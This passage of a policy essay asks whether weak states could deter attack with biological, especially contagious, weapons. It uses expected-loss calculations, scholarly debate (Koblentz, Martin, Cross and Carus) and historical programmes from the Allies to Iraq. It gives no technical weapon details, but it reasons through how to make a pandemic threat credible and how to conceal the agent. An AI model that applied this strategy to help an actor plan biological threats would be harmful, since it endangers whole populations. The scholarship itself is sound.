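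The result changes if the weapon can be released by accident. With a 0.5% chance of accidental release each year, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%, and the expected loss is about 49. That is nearly the 50 the defender wanted to save, so the threat would need about a 98% chance of deterring an attack to be worth making. If the chance of an attack was only 50% to begin with, the defender's expected loss without the weapon would be 25, about half the expected loss from accidents alone.

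The attacker also has to consider accidents. If an accidental outbreak would hurt it as much as a deliberate release, leaving the weapon in place means an expected loss of about 49 over the decade. Attacking now brings a gain of 10 and a 2% risk of release, which is an expected loss of 20, for a net loss of 10. If the attack would also destroy the weapon, attacking is the better option, so the deterrent gives the attacker a reason to attack.

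Deterrence therefore depends on how much an attack by the adversary would raise the risk of release, which is Schelling's point about assurance. In this example, an attack must raise that risk by more than one percentage point, to nearly 6%.

The British survey suggests that this difference may be hard to widen. Automation added about 12 points to the public's estimate of the chance of nuclear use after NATO crossed the line, but also about 13 points to their estimate of the chance of a mistaken launch with no line crossed. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents might make the threatened state more willing to back down. That is plausible when the threat comes from Russia, whose arsenal NATO could not have destroyed by fighting in Estonia, but a weak state with one small programme would be more tempting to attack.

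### A reputation for madness

If no rational leader would carry out a self-destructive threat, a leader might make the threat more believable by seeming irrational. Richard Nixon promoted this idea, which became known as the madman theory. Latham (2026) observes in *Trump's erratic, chaotic shifts in strategy follow a long tradition* that Washington again seems to regard unpredictability as a strategic asset.

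*Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus 2019) was the first large statistical test of the madman theory. It used news reports to measure how mad other people thought each leader was. In a correction published the following year, McManus concluded that a reputation for madness was "purely harmful" to general deterrence, because other states were more likely to start military disputes with such leaders. In crises already under way, a strong reputation for madness was usually harmful or useless. But adversaries were less likely to respond with force to a leader who had a slight reputation for madness and whose country held less than about 40% of the two sides' combined military capabilities.

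This exception may help weak states only in disputes they start, whereas deterrence is meant to prevent disputes. For deterrence, the corrected results are worse for weak states than for strong ones, because the harm from a reputation for madness grew as the leader's relative power declined.

The evidence has limits. Journalists may call a leader mad partly because a confrontation is coming, although McManus measured each reputation a year before the dispute. Saddam Hussein also appears in 12 of the 20 cases that most influenced the deterrence result, so the result may partly reflect his unusual career. *Four Types of Madness* (2019) cautions that "madness" covers many dispositions, only some of which may help in bargaining. *Madman or Mad Genius* reports five survey experiments in which perceived madness gave leaders limited advantages abroad but significantly hurt them at home. In *Why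 Trump's madman act doesn't work*, Talmadge and Seitz (2025) expect the tactic to have little future success, even for an American president.

McManus's explanation is that adversaries don't trust a madman's promise of peace. In the worked example, an adversary facing such a leader expects a higher risk of release after an attack, but also a higher risk when nobody has attacked. If both risks rise together, the leader gains nothing and gives the adversary a stronger motive to strike first.

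### Leaders who expect to die

So far the defender has been a country with a single set of interests, but a dictator facing overthrow may find the weapon very attractive even though it is a poor choice for the country. Suppose the leader counts an invasion as a loss of 900, because it would probably mean death, and still counts a release as a loss of 1,000. A threat with a 2% release risk is then worth making if it has more than about a 2% chance of deterring the invasion. Including the risk of accidents over ten years raises the required chance to only about 7.5%.

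This seems the most serious reason to believe a self-destructive threat, because it requires the leader only to be selfish, not irrational. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Why North Korea's bioweapons program will find coronavirus inspiration* attributes this indifference to Kim Jong Un, though mainly to argue that he would not guard against a laboratory accident. Outsiders can only guess how far any particular leader would go.

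In one counterexample, Fidel Castro pressed Moscow in the early 1980s to take a harder line against Washington, and even suggested nuclear strikes. According to the Soviet interviews, he stopped after Soviet officials briefed him on what strikes on the United States would do to Cuba's environment. The account rests on a Soviet general's recollections, but it suggests that a bold leader may not have thought through the harm to their own country, and may reconsider once someone explains it.

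A doomed leader also needs other people to carry out the threat. Bennett points out that the United States struck roughly 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the 2026 war and that many senior figures died, but the structure of government survived. Officials who expect to outlive their leader have far more to lose from an epidemic than the leader does. A ruler who becomes certain of dying whatever the adversary does is no longer bargaining, so the adversary would gain nothing by holding back.

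### Vaccines and closed borders

The threat would be easier to believe if the defender could protect itself. If vaccines or closed borders cut the loss it would suffer in a release from 1,000 to 200, it would need only about a 7% chance of deterring, or 25% once accidents are included. An adversary would have to take the threat seriously even if the protection did not work, because credibility depends on whether the defender's leaders believe it works. False confidence would therefore make the threat more credible and its consequences worse.

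North Korea's experience with COVID-19 is a useful test of how well an isolated state can keep a disease out. Nothing suggests that its government had a weapon in mind when it closed the border, and a Stimson Center report found no sign in the official public record of an advanced North Korean biological weapons programme. The country acted very early, halting foreign tourism on 22 January 2020 and closing the border on 25 January, according to Shin, writing for the Nautilus Institute. CSIS's *Splendid Isolation* found similar restrictions during the Ebola and MERS outbreaks, so such measures were already established practice.

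North Korea also had advantages against the virus, since most people never met foreigners and the state already restricted travel inside the country. But The Conversation's *North Korea* notes that many people in the north crossed the border illegally. The Omicron variant eventually entered the country, where the population was unvaccinated. An expert interviewed in Think Global Health's *North Korea's COVID-19 Crisis* thought it had most likely come from China, possibly through smugglers. If the government's earlier claims to have no cases were true, one of the most closed countries in the world had delayed the virus for about two years.

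A state that released a disease in response to an invasion might not have the two years to prepare that North Korea had. North Korea closed its border in peacetime, whereas the invaded state would have enemy soldiers and refugees crossing its border. A vaccination campaign large enough to protect the whole population would be hard to hide and could show the adversary which disease to prepare for. It could also look like preparation for a first strike.

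### Harm to third countries

The worked example leaves out a lot. It assumes that both sides know how much harm a release would do, and it covers only one possible attack, though a state might face several crises in ten years. Most importantly, it includes only two countries, but a contagious disease would spread to neighbours, allies and trading partners that had no part in the quarrel.

Nuclear planners faced a milder version of this problem. SIOP-62, the first integrated American war plan, limited surface explosions in some areas to reduce fallout on civilians there and in nearby allied countries, but Burr and Savranskaya report that its radiation would still have exceeded the limits set by the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Soviet models predicted that nuclear strikes on every NATO airfield would spread contamination across Eastern Europe and into Soviet territory. Both governments understood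 the danger to their allies and kept planning, so concern for third countries is probably a weak restraint on a state that thinks its survival is at stake.

Third countries might do more. If they believe that an attack on the weak state could cause a pandemic, they have a strong reason to restrain the attacker, and some may have more influence over the attacker than the weak state does. The best case for an uncontrollable deterrent is that it makes the weak state's survival matter to countries that would otherwise ignore it. But the same countries also have reason to want the weapon gone, and they might support sanctions, share intelligence or help disarm the weak state.

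Outsiders deciding whether to support an attack on the weapon have to compare the chances of a release, because a pandemic would be just as bad for them whether it followed an attack or an accident. Suppose an attack carries a 2% risk of release and ten years of waiting carries a 4.9% risk. Outsiders who believed those numbers, and thought an attack would destroy the weapon, would side with the attacker. If they instead put the accident risk at 0.1% a year, or about 1% over the decade, they would try to stop the attack. Timing also matters, because outsiders can disarm a state more safely before its weapon is ready.

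A state that had openly threatened to release a disease would also be an obvious suspect whenever a new one appeared nearby, even naturally. Pilch and Pomper warn that governments might mistake a natural epidemic for an attack, and recall that people initially suspected bioterrorism when plague broke out in western India in 1994. Russia and India both reserve the right to answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, so a false accusation could be as dangerous as a real release.

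To win outsiders' protection, a weak state would have to convince them that its weapon was safe if left alone but dangerous if someone attacked. Letting them inspect its safety measures would make this easier, but inspectors would also learn where the weapon was, and an adversary could use that information to destroy it.

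## Whether biological weapons can deter

The worked example assumed an attacker who knows that the weapon exists and expects a release to do enormous damage. Political scientists disagree about whether a state with biological weapons can count on either. Susan Martin argued in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2002 that such weapons could let even small states deter threats to their vital interests and keep great powers from intervening. She thought the weapons were poorly suited to the battlefield and that their main attraction was deterrence. She accepted that the effects of a biological attack are harder to predict than those of a nuclear one, but argued that the possible destruction is so great that even a small chance of successful retaliation should deter an attacker. She expected a "biological revolution" to reach more states than the nuclear revolution had, because biological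 weapons are easier to acquire.

Koblentz (2004), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, agreed that a biological attack could, under the right conditions, kill as many people as a nuclear device, but he denied that this makes biological weapons a comparable deterrent. In his account, a strategic deterrent must offer assured retaliation. Nuclear weapons can do this because they are reliable, no effective defence exists against their effects, and some can survive a first strike. A state could not be sure that its biological weapons would cause as much damage.

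Martin therefore sets a lower standard for deterrence than Koblentz does, since she requires only a risk of terrible retaliation. Schelling's work on threats that leave something to chance supports her on this point. But the risk must stay large enough to deter, and most of Koblentz's objections give an attacker reasons to think it can reduce the risk. In the worked example, a 2% chance of release deterred an attacker who stood to gain 10 and lose 1,000. Suppose only half of all releases would start a serious outbreak, and preparation would halve the damage. The expected loss is then 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5, which is less than the gain of 10, so the attack is worthwhile again.

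### The poor man's atomic bomb

Martin's view resembles a popular one. Writers have called biological weapons "the poor man's atomic bomb" since at least 1984, implying that they are cheap and serve the same purpose as nuclear weapons. Estimates like those in a 1969 United Nations study encouraged the belief that they are cheap. The study put the cost of causing one civilian casualty per square kilometre at about $800 with nuclear weapons and $1 with biological weapons, though Koblentz notes that nobody knows how these figures were calculated.

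In *The Myth of Biological Weapons as the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, Koblentz (2015) attacks the second claim. Replying to Baum's proposal for non-contagious biological deterrents, he objects to the assumption that weapons that can kill equally many people must have the same political effects. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), add that studies of proliferation do not support the idea that states use biological weapons as a stopgap while they work towards a nuclear arsenal. They also point out that France, Britain and the United States gave up biological weapons and relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence. That is good evidence that nuclear weapons are the better deterrent, but we can learn little from it about a state that cannot get them.

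### Koblentz's three grounds

Koblentz's first reason is that the effects of a biological attack are hard to predict. Scientists have measured the blast, heat and radiation of nuclear explosions and know what each does to people and equipment. The effects of a biological attack are delayed and vary with the surroundings and the people exposed, and a state could not learn much more about them without experimenting on large numbers of people. An attacker can reduce the uncertainty by waiting for favourable conditions, but a retaliating state may not be able to choose the time or place.

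Furmanski (2015), a medical historian who took part in the same debate, makes this point more forcefully. He calls the effects of biological weapons "speculative and unproven" and thinks that the best-known forecasts of mass casualties usually describe the worst case. The people who made such forecasts often had careers and budgets that depended on persuading officials of the danger. The United States ran an offensive programme from 1942 to 1969. Soldiers wanted weapons that would work when they needed them, and according to Furmanski no branch of the US armed forces showed much enthusiasm for biological weapons except the Chemical Corps, which sponsored them.

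The second reason is that defences exist. Masks and filters can prevent exposure, and vaccines can protect people before an attack. Because diseases take days or weeks to develop, doctors may also have time to treat those exposed. Koblentz argues that a defender need not keep all these defences ready all the time. If they are available, the state making the threat cannot be confident that its retaliation would do unacceptable damage.

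The historical evidence on whether medical measures can protect people from a biological attack is mixed. Furmanski cites the 2001 anthrax letters. Seven postal workers developed inhaled anthrax and two died, although experts had expected about 90% of such cases to be fatal. No more postal workers fell ill once everyone who might have been exposed was taking antibiotics. He also cites the American swine flu campaign of 1976, which vaccinated 40 million people in three months, but this was less than a fifth of the population. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States set out to vaccinate soldiers and health workers against smallpox. Koblentz reports that by late 2003 the campaign had reached more than 500,000 military personnel but fewer than 40,000 of the 440,000 civilians it had planned for. An army preparing to invade can evidently protect itself quite well, but a threat of punishment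 is directed mainly at civilians at home.

Koblentz also argues in his 2004 article that attackers have a large advantage in biological warfare, and that defending a whole population against many possible agents would be daunting. This is in tension with his claim that defences make these weapons poor deterrents. The two claims are compatible if the defender knows roughly what to expect, because it can then concentrate on a few diseases. The argument about defences therefore depends heavily on the argument about secrecy.

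States hide biological weapons programmes because the weapons are illegal and widely abhorred, and because surprise makes them more effective. But a hidden weapon, like the Soviet Perimeter system, can't deter anyone who hasn't heard of it. In 2004 Koblentz treated secrecy as a consequence of the existence of defences, but by 2015 he counted it as a separate reason to doubt that biological weapons can deter. He cites the political scientist Robert Pape, who argued that a military strategy that depends on surprise has no coercive value. Iraq in 1991 and, reportedly, North Korea in the late 1960s relied on unconventional weapons that their adversaries did not know about.

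Secrecy is also a fragile way to protect a deterrent. Senior insiders from the Soviet programme defected in 1989 and 1992, and the head of Iraq's weapons programmes defected in 1995. An adversary that learned the details from a defector could quietly stockpile the right treatments, while the state might still believe its weapon protected it. Defectors can also reveal where missiles are hidden, but any missiles that survive an attack are as destructive as before.

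### Proof of possession

A nuclear test is a nearly ideal way to prove that a state has the weapon. It convinces other governments that the weapon works without doing much to help them survive an attack. Koblentz observes that this is why the superpowers flaunted their nuclear forces during the Cold War.

A state has no easy way to prove that it has a biological weapon. Announcing one is easy, so an adversary may not believe it, and a realistic demonstration would mean infecting people. Koblentz argues that to be convincing, the state would have to reveal which agents it had and how it could deliver them. This would help the adversary prepare, and the state would be admitting that it had violated international law. According to Cross and Carus, only the United States and Egypt have ever publicly disclosed a biological weapons capability while they had one.

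Cross and Carus conclude that biological weapons are ineffective as a strategic deterrent, because a state would have to announce that it had the weapons and meant to use them. They consider such announcements untenable now that almost every state has joined the BWC. But a leader who expects to be overthrown might accept sanctions and disgrace to survive, and North Korea has accepted both for its nuclear weapons. Willingness to break the treaty would not solve the military problem, however, because the evidence needed to prove the threat would also help the adversary's doctors prepare for it. Disclosing the weapon privately to the adversary might reduce the political damage but would give its doctors the same help.

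The dilemma is less severe if the state can prove that it has a weapon without revealing which one. It might show that it has capable scientists and suitable laboratories, and let the adversary infer the rest. Most possible solutions to the dilemma are versions of this idea.

### Ambiguity, civilian laboratories and bluff

Israel practises deliberate ambiguity. It has not signed the BWC and, according to NTI's *Israel Biological Overview*, has never made a public policy statement on biological weapons. This lets Israel avoid admitting guilt and gives an adversary no particular disease to prepare for. It is hard to know whether this ambiguity deters anyone, because other governments believe that Israel has nuclear weapons. Cross and Carus note that the reports of an Israeli biological programme are old and that no reliable evidence shows that it continued into this century.

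Ambiguity deters better when outsiders have some independent evidence of a weapons programme. Cross and Carus report that a considerable amount is known about Taiwan's secret nuclear weapons programme, while the many reports of a possible biological programme there in the 1970s and 1980s contain no details. A nuclear programme tends to leave enough traces that a government's silence about it seems threatening, but a biological programme may leave so few that outsiders take silence to mean there is no programme.

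Visible civilian laboratories would show outsiders that a state might be able to make biological weapons. Governments have long understood that the same scientists and equipment can serve medicine or weapons. In 1948 David Ben-Gurion, soon to be Israel's first prime minister, ordered an agent in Europe to recruit Jewish scientists who could "increase the capacity to kill masses or to cure masses", according to Cohen (2001), in *Israel and Chemical/Biological Weapons*. The BWC permits peaceful and protective work, so a state could build impressive laboratories without admitting any interest in weapons.

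Such laboratories are too common to deter an adversary on their own. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, estimated that more than 100 countries were able to develop biological weapons. An adversary that does not fear the others would need a further reason to fear this one. The capability is also of little use after a surprise attack, which might destroy the laboratories before the state has made a weapon.

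Suspicion can provoke such an attack. In 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, which officials believed was linked to chemical weapons for al-Qaeda. Some administration officials doubted the intelligence and the legal case. But Koblentz recounts that the national security adviser, Sandy Berger, asked what they would say if they spared the plant and nerve gas was then released in the New York subway. Fear of chemical weapons, which was supposed to deter a strike, became the argument for it. A government that deliberately made its laboratories look slightly suspicious would take the same risk.

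Bluffing is the cheapest option because the state would not need a weapon. It would also avoid laboratory accidents and could truthfully deny breaking the treaty if inspectors arrived. But if nobody can prove possession, states with and without a weapon can make the same threat, and a sensible adversary will discount both. Even an adversary that believes the threat may not back down. Writing about his book *Living Weapons* for Rorotoko, Koblentz recalls that Colin Powell told the UN in February 2003 there could be "no doubt" that Iraq had biological weapons. Every American allegation about Iraq's biological activities turned out to be wrong, but the belief that Iraq had these weapons had helped to justify an invasion instead of preventing one.

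### Contagious and unfamiliar agents

Koblentz's case looks weakest for contagious weapons. He and Furmanski mostly discuss agents that a state must deliver over a target, and their 2015 articles argue against a proposal that excluded contagious agents. A government that only wants to terrify its adversary with the prospect of an epidemic can deliver the agent much less precisely.

Koblentz's earlier article supports this objection. Writing in 2004 about attacks on whole societies, he accepted that delay and uncertain coverage matter less when the attacker needs neither precision nor quick results. He thought that agents that can cause epidemics are well suited to such attacks, and that public dread could magnify the effect of even a small one. He had in mind an aggressor who could choose when to attack. But a state that threatens an epidemic as punishment doesn't need precision or speed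 either, so his point about uncertainty is much weaker.

Baum made a stronger claim about fear, writing that the extra fear these weapons cause "only makes them more powerful as a deterrent", as quoted in The Trench's *Nuclear outrage*, a hostile response by the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders. Zanders mocks the idea, and Baum has since written on his *Debate Page* that non-contagious biological weapons are "not so promising after all". Yet Brett Edwards, who rejected biological deterrence, conceded in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the qualities that make the weapons abominable may also add to their appeal. Baum's example was the anthrax letters, but these frightened people after the disease had appeared. A deterrent has to frighten an adversary beforehand, when the only evidence is a threat.

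The main uncertainty with a contagious agent is how far it would spread, since it could reach the state that released it. Cross and Carus argue that, after COVID-19, the unpredictable and indiscriminate effects of a pandemic agent would discourage any state from using one deliberately. They think a massive release would be in nobody's interest, except perhaps that of a hypothetical apocalyptic group. If they are right, an adversary has more reason to doubt that anyone would carry out such an attack, even though it has less reason to doubt the damage.

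Defences are also less reassuring when the defender doesn't know which agent an attacker will use. Koblentz acknowledges that most vaccines and treatments work only against particular diseases, that doctors have few effective treatments for viral infections, and that defensive research tends to lag behind offensive research. When he wrote, a new vaccine typically took eight to ten years to develop. Some of the agents that Iraq and the Soviet Union chose had also surprised American experts. Quarantine can slow a contagious disease, and buildings with filtered air protect people from any agent, but few civilians have access to such buildings.

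Yelena Biberman's *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* predicts that this problem will grow. There are two main types of nuclear weapon, but genetically engineered weapons could take countless forms, which limits what countermeasures can do. Biberman concludes that attacks with such weapons would be nearly impossible to deter. Martin makes a different claim, that the weapons would be good at deterring others. A weapon that nobody can detect or trace is ideal for an attacker who hopes to escape punishment, but a state can't use it to deter others unless they know the state has it.

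An unfamiliar agent may defeat the adversary's defences while it stays unknown, but the adversary then has no particular reason to believe it exists. Once the state provides convincing evidence, the adversary's scientists can start work on a response. In a short crisis they might not finish in time, and that could be enough for the deterrent to work. A state that revealed its weapon on the eve of an invasion would leave the adversary little time to develop a vaccine, but it would also have little time to convince anyone. The adversary might also have political reasons to dismiss a claim made at such a convenient moment.

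Galamas (2008), in *Biological Weapons, Nuclear Weapons and Deterrence*, argues that biotechnology may remove some of the disadvantages that have limited the strategic use of biological weapons, including their uncertain and delayed effects. He argues that this could make them better deterrents against nuclear-armed states. Such progress would weaken Koblentz's first ground and possibly his second, but it would not give a government a safe way to prove what it had. A more reliable weapon might also make secrecy more valuable, because its owner would lose more if an adversary prepared for it.

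Koblentz's claim that biological weapons cannot offer assured retaliation still holds for a contagious agent, but for partly different reasons. Uncertain delivery and existing vaccines weaken the threat less than he suggests, while proving possession is as difficult as ever. The harm that the weapon could do to the state using it hardly matters to his argument about other agents, but with a contagious agent it becomes a central reason to doubt the threat.

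### A deterrent needs an author

Deterrence by punishment requires the adversary to know who would punish it, and for what. Biological weapons are better suited to covert attacks, which work best if the victim never finds out. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released biological agents a dozen times in the early 1990s, and nobody noticed until its leaders were tried years later, partly because none of the releases worked. When Koblentz was writing, two years after the anthrax letters, the FBI still had not identified the sender.

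Cross and Carus think biological weapons are useful to states mainly because of this deniability. They expect assassinations, sabotage and attacks on an enemy's economy to be more likely uses than mass attacks. A government that publicly threatened to retaliate with an epidemic would give up that deniability, because it could not expect an adversary who believed the threat to accept a later outbreak as a coincidence.

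A deterrent can still work despite this loss. A government that has carried out its threat can say so, and an epidemic that began during an invasion would have an obvious suspect anyway. A more serious difficulty is that someone else could exploit the threat. Koblentz warns of a catalytic war, in which a third party secretly provokes a war between two others. His example is a state or terrorist group that attacks American forces in the Middle East and leaves evidence pointing to another country. A state that had openly claimed to have a contagious weapon would be convenient to frame.

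Nuclear powers had a similar worry in the 1960s. Koblentz wrote that it faded in the 1970s because the Non-Proliferation Treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and new warning systems let the superpowers track incoming aircraft and missiles. He saw no comparable safeguards against biological attack.

### Weapons for surprise

Koblentz believes biological weapons mainly attract dissatisfied states, meaning those willing to use violence to change the status quo. A state planning aggression has already decided to ignore the rules, so it has less reason to avoid an outlawed weapon than a state that relies on the goodwill of others. Attackers also benefit more from surprise, and they can prepare their own side for retaliation before they begin. Disease leaves cities and factories standing for a conqueror to use. Koblentz (2009) thought American conventional superiority made these weapons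 more attractive to weaker dissatisfied states.

Koblentz compares biological weapons to the concealed knives and sword canes that a nineteenth-century newspaper condemned as useless for defence and "fit only for attack". He also notes that in the twentieth century the state that started the fighting was always the first to use lethal chemical weapons. This is suggestive, but chemical weapons do not spread from person to person, and first use in a war is poor evidence about what a government hoped to gain from owning a weapon in peacetime. Koblentz says that secrecy makes motives hard to study, so he infers them largely from what the weapons can do.

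A weak state that wants only to survive is not dissatisfied in this sense. Koblentz allows for such states in a footnote to the 2004 article, writing that states expecting no outside help if attacked may not feel limited in how they defend themselves. An isolated weak state is in this position and has fewer friends to lose by breaking the BWC, although the weapon would still be as hard to prove and as dangerous to release.

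Koblentz also concedes that biological weapons may deter an adversary from using its own, which he calls in-kind deterrence. The Allied programmes of the Second World War served this purpose at least in part, because Allied governments feared a German biological attack. But a weak state usually fears an invasion or an air campaign by conventional forces, and its main adversary may have no biological weapons.

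The other concession is that such weapons may contribute to general deterrence, the caution that a state's overall strength induces in others before any crisis begins. This is probably the most that a weak state could expect. Rumours of a biological programme might lead an adversary to vaccinate its troops, move its bases further away or delay a war while it prepares. The United States still invaded Iraq in 2003 after vaccinating its troops.

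## What state biological weapons programmes were for

If states wanted biological weapons mainly for deterrence, the history of their programmes should show it. Cross and Carus count only about two dozen countries that have had such programmes since 1900. Seven countries had one between the world wars, and the number peaked at ten in the late 1970s. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon.

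Other counts are higher. Koblentz, using a 2002 report by the US Congress's audit office, wrote that the number of states suspected of developing biological weapons had risen from four in 1972 to thirteen. But suspicions are unreliable, as the false allegations against Iraq in 2003 showed. According to Arms Control Today, the State Department's list of suspected states in 2005 was China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. Twenty years later it accused only Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes. Some programmes may have closed in between, but American officials may also have become more careful after Iraq.

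Intelligence agencies have both overestimated and underestimated biological weapons programmes. During the Second World War, the Allies overestimated German work and seem to have had no idea how large the Japanese programme was. Towards the end of the Cold War, American intelligence greatly underestimated the Soviet programme. Cross and Carus think that agencies still cannot reliably detect a small covert programme, which casts some doubt on their claim that the number of states pursuing these weapons is at an all-time low.

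Undetected programmes matter less for the question of deterrence. They are unlikely to include successful deterrents, because a programme cannot deter an adversary that has not noticed it. The table gives short answers for the most informative cases.

| Programme | What its leaders seem to have wanted | Contagious agents? | Did adversaries know? | Did it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and the United States, 1940s | Retaliation in kind | Mainly not | No | No sign of it |
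| Soviet Union, 1970s and 1980s | Weapons for a major war | Yes | They suspected, but not the scale | No sign of it |
| South Africa, 1981–1993 | Covert killing | Mainly not | Largely not | No sign of it |
| North Korea, late 1960s | Freedom to provoke the United States | Unknown | No | No |
| Iraq, 1990–1991 | Deterrence, and probably surprise attack | No | Of the weapons, but not of the secret reserve | Disputed |
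| Syria, 2012 | To keep foreign forces out | Unknown; the known arsenal was chemical | Yes, of the chemical weapons | Unclear |

### Britain and the United States

The wartime Allies wanted to be able to answer a German biological attack with one of their own. By one account, the fall of France in June 1940 persuaded Lord Hankey, the British minister who oversaw the work, that an offensive capability was the best defence. The American programme followed in 1942. Cross and Carus doubt that fear of Germany fully explains the American programme. They think American officials accepted poorly sourced reports of German activity because the reports justified a programme that leading scientific advisers already wanted.

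Hitler had forbidden offensive work on biological weapons, although the SS did some anyway. The Allies were therefore preparing to retaliate against an attack Hitler did not intend to make. They also kept their preparations secret until after the war, so Germany had no particular reason to be deterred by them.

For a few months in 1940, Britain was close to being a weak state in the sense used here, because it expected an invasion by an enemy that had just defeated its main ally. Its army planned to use poison gas against German troops on the landing beaches, which would have been deterrence by denial if the Germans had known about it. No biological weapon was ready, so we can't infer from this plan what Britain would have done with one. But even later in the war, the British saw biological weapons as a response to other biological weapons, not as a way to prevent a conventional invasion.

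Nuclear weapons then took over most of this role. American interest in biological weapons revived during the Korean War and again under John F. Kennedy, whose administration wanted unconventional weapons for limited wars below the nuclear threshold. In 1968 Denis Healey, the British defence secretary, told a parliamentary committee that Britain had not felt the need for chemical or biological weapons to retaliate with because it had nuclear weapons. According to Koblentz, the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 for a similar reason, because it thought its nuclear and conventional forces were enough both to threaten mass civilian casualties and to deter biological attacks by others.

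### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union drew the opposite lesson. Shortly after the American renunciation, it decided to greatly expand its own programme, and it continued after joining the BWC. A ban can make a weapon look more valuable to a government that expects its rivals to obey, and Koblentz suggests that the treaties may have helped inspire the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union began new efforts after both the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of biological weapons, and the BWC. The Protocol may also have contributed to Japan's interest.

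The Soviet programme lasted more than six decades, eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and included contagious agents such as smallpox. This counts against Cross and Carus's argument that fear of uncontrollable effects has long put countries off biological weapons, because one of the two most powerful governments in the world knew about those effects and went ahead.

The purpose of the Soviet programme is harder to establish. Koblentz writes that the Soviet Union had plans to use biological weapons both behind enemy lines and against cities and farmland. He also quotes the political scientist John Steinbruner, who speculated that Soviet planners might have hoped to weaken the cities of Western Europe enough for an army to occupy them. Cross and Carus find so little evidence of a Soviet doctrine that they question whether the military had one for the battlefield. They cite Ken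 Alibek, a senior scientist who defected in 1992, as saying that biological and nuclear weapons differed in their effects, which suggests that the two would have complemented each other.

None of these purposes is deterrence. The Soviet programme had the country's highest security classification, above even the nuclear programme. The United States publicly accused Moscow of breaking the BWC in 1984 but had little idea of the scale of the effort. A state that wanted to deter its adversary with contagious weapons is unlikely to have hidden them so carefully, and the Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear warheads to deter attack.

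Secrecy also weakened the leadership's control. In May 1990, under American and British pressure, Mikhail Gorbachev secretly ordered a halt to the work of Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that developed and produced biological weapons. Koblentz recounts that Biopreparat's head, General Yury Kalinin, inserted a loophole that let funding continue, then withheld the decree from the directors of his institutes. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador at the time, thought that the people at the top "probably did not know everything". Schelling's point that a threat must include an assurance applies here, because a leader who cannot find out what the weapons scientists are doing cannot promise an adversary that they will stop.

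Democracies had this problem too. In 1975 a congressional investigation found that the CIA had kept a small stock of toxins for covert operations years after the president ordered all such material destroyed.

### South Africa

South Africa in the 1980s was closer than the superpowers to the kind of weak state that the argument is about. It was diplomatically isolated, faced guerrilla movements at home and Soviet-backed forces in Angola, and could not count on anyone to rescue it. From 1981 to 1993 it ran a chemical and biological weapons programme called Project Coast.

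The programme was meant to disrupt enemies of the state, and it supplied covert units with poisons and disease agents for assassinations. Rhodesia, another isolated white-minority government, had earlier used biological agents against guerrillas. Cross and Carus note that Rhodesia's political leaders tried hard to distance themselves from the effort. Victims and their allies usually did not detect such attacks, which suited the people who ordered them but meant the attacks could not deter anyone.

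South Africa did want a deterrent, and it built six nuclear weapons to serve as one. It planned to keep them secret at first and then, in a severe crisis, reveal them to Western governments in the hope that they would intervene. The same government therefore had biological and nuclear weapons at the same time, and chose the nuclear ones to influence foreign powers. This is only one case, but it is unusually informative because the government's other options were poor.

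Oversight failed here too. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era abuses, found that the military committee responsible for Project Coast had been grossly negligent. A contagious weapon under such management would have endangered South Africans, whatever its effect on foreigners.

### North Korea in the late 1960s

North Korea may have been the first state to behave as if a biological deterrent already protected it. It became much more aggressive in the late 1960s, and in January 1968 it seized an American intelligence ship, the USS *Pueblo*. Koblentz cites Joseph Bermudez, a specialist on the North Korean military, who reported that the leadership believed its new chemical and biological weapons would prevent a strong American response.

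Washington did not know about the weapons. By this account, American forcefulness surprised the North Koreans, who moderated their behaviour and reconsidered the deterrent value of their unconventional weapons. North Korea's mistake is understandable, because leaders who have just paid for a fearsome weapon may assume that others are thinking about it too.

The evidence is thin, because it comes from outside analysis of one of the world's most secretive governments and groups chemical and biological weapons together. The United States also stopped short of a military strike after the *Pueblo* seizure for reasons unrelated to these weapons, which it did not know about. If the account is right, though, the weapons made their owner bolder even though they deterred nobody. That endangers the owner as well as its neighbours, because the owner takes risks in the belief that the weapons protect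 it.

### Iraq's hidden reserve

Iraq is the best-documented case of a state that tried to use biological weapons to protect itself from a much stronger enemy. The programme's purpose changed more than once. A first attempt in 1972 was directed at opponents of the regime and failed. Interest revived during the war with Iran in the 1980s. After Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to have weapons ready before an American-led coalition could attack. The agents Iraq is known to have weaponised were not contagious.

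Saddam relied partly on open claims and threats. According to the Washington Institute's *The Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (1991), he claimed to have missiles that could carry biological weapons, and American officials had already said that Iraq was capable of biological warfare. He also threatened to use weapons of mass destruction against Israel if the coalition attacked him. The coalition therefore took the danger seriously, but still attacked in January 1991.

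This was a failure of deterrence, but not quite the one that matters most for a weak state. Saddam was trying to keep Kuwait, which he had just conquered, and an adversary could doubt that he would risk everything for it. The better test is whether his weapons stopped the coalition from going on to Baghdad to overthrow him.

Koblentz describes Saddam Hussein's secret reserve of mobile missiles with chemical and biological warheads. Their commanders had authority to fire if a nuclear weapon struck Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership there. Saddam pre-delegated this authority for much the same reason that the Soviet Union built Perimeter. Neither Israel nor the United States knew about these arrangements.

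The ignorance was dangerous for both sides. The coalition's air campaign opened with attacks on Iraq's leadership and communications, so its pilots were unknowingly trying to create one of the two conditions for a launch. If American planners had known, they might have chosen other targets, and the reserve would then have had some deterrent effect. Because they didn't know, Iraq took on the full risk of pre-delegation without any of the benefit. The commanders never fired, and it is not publicly known how close they came.

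### Who deterred whom in 1991

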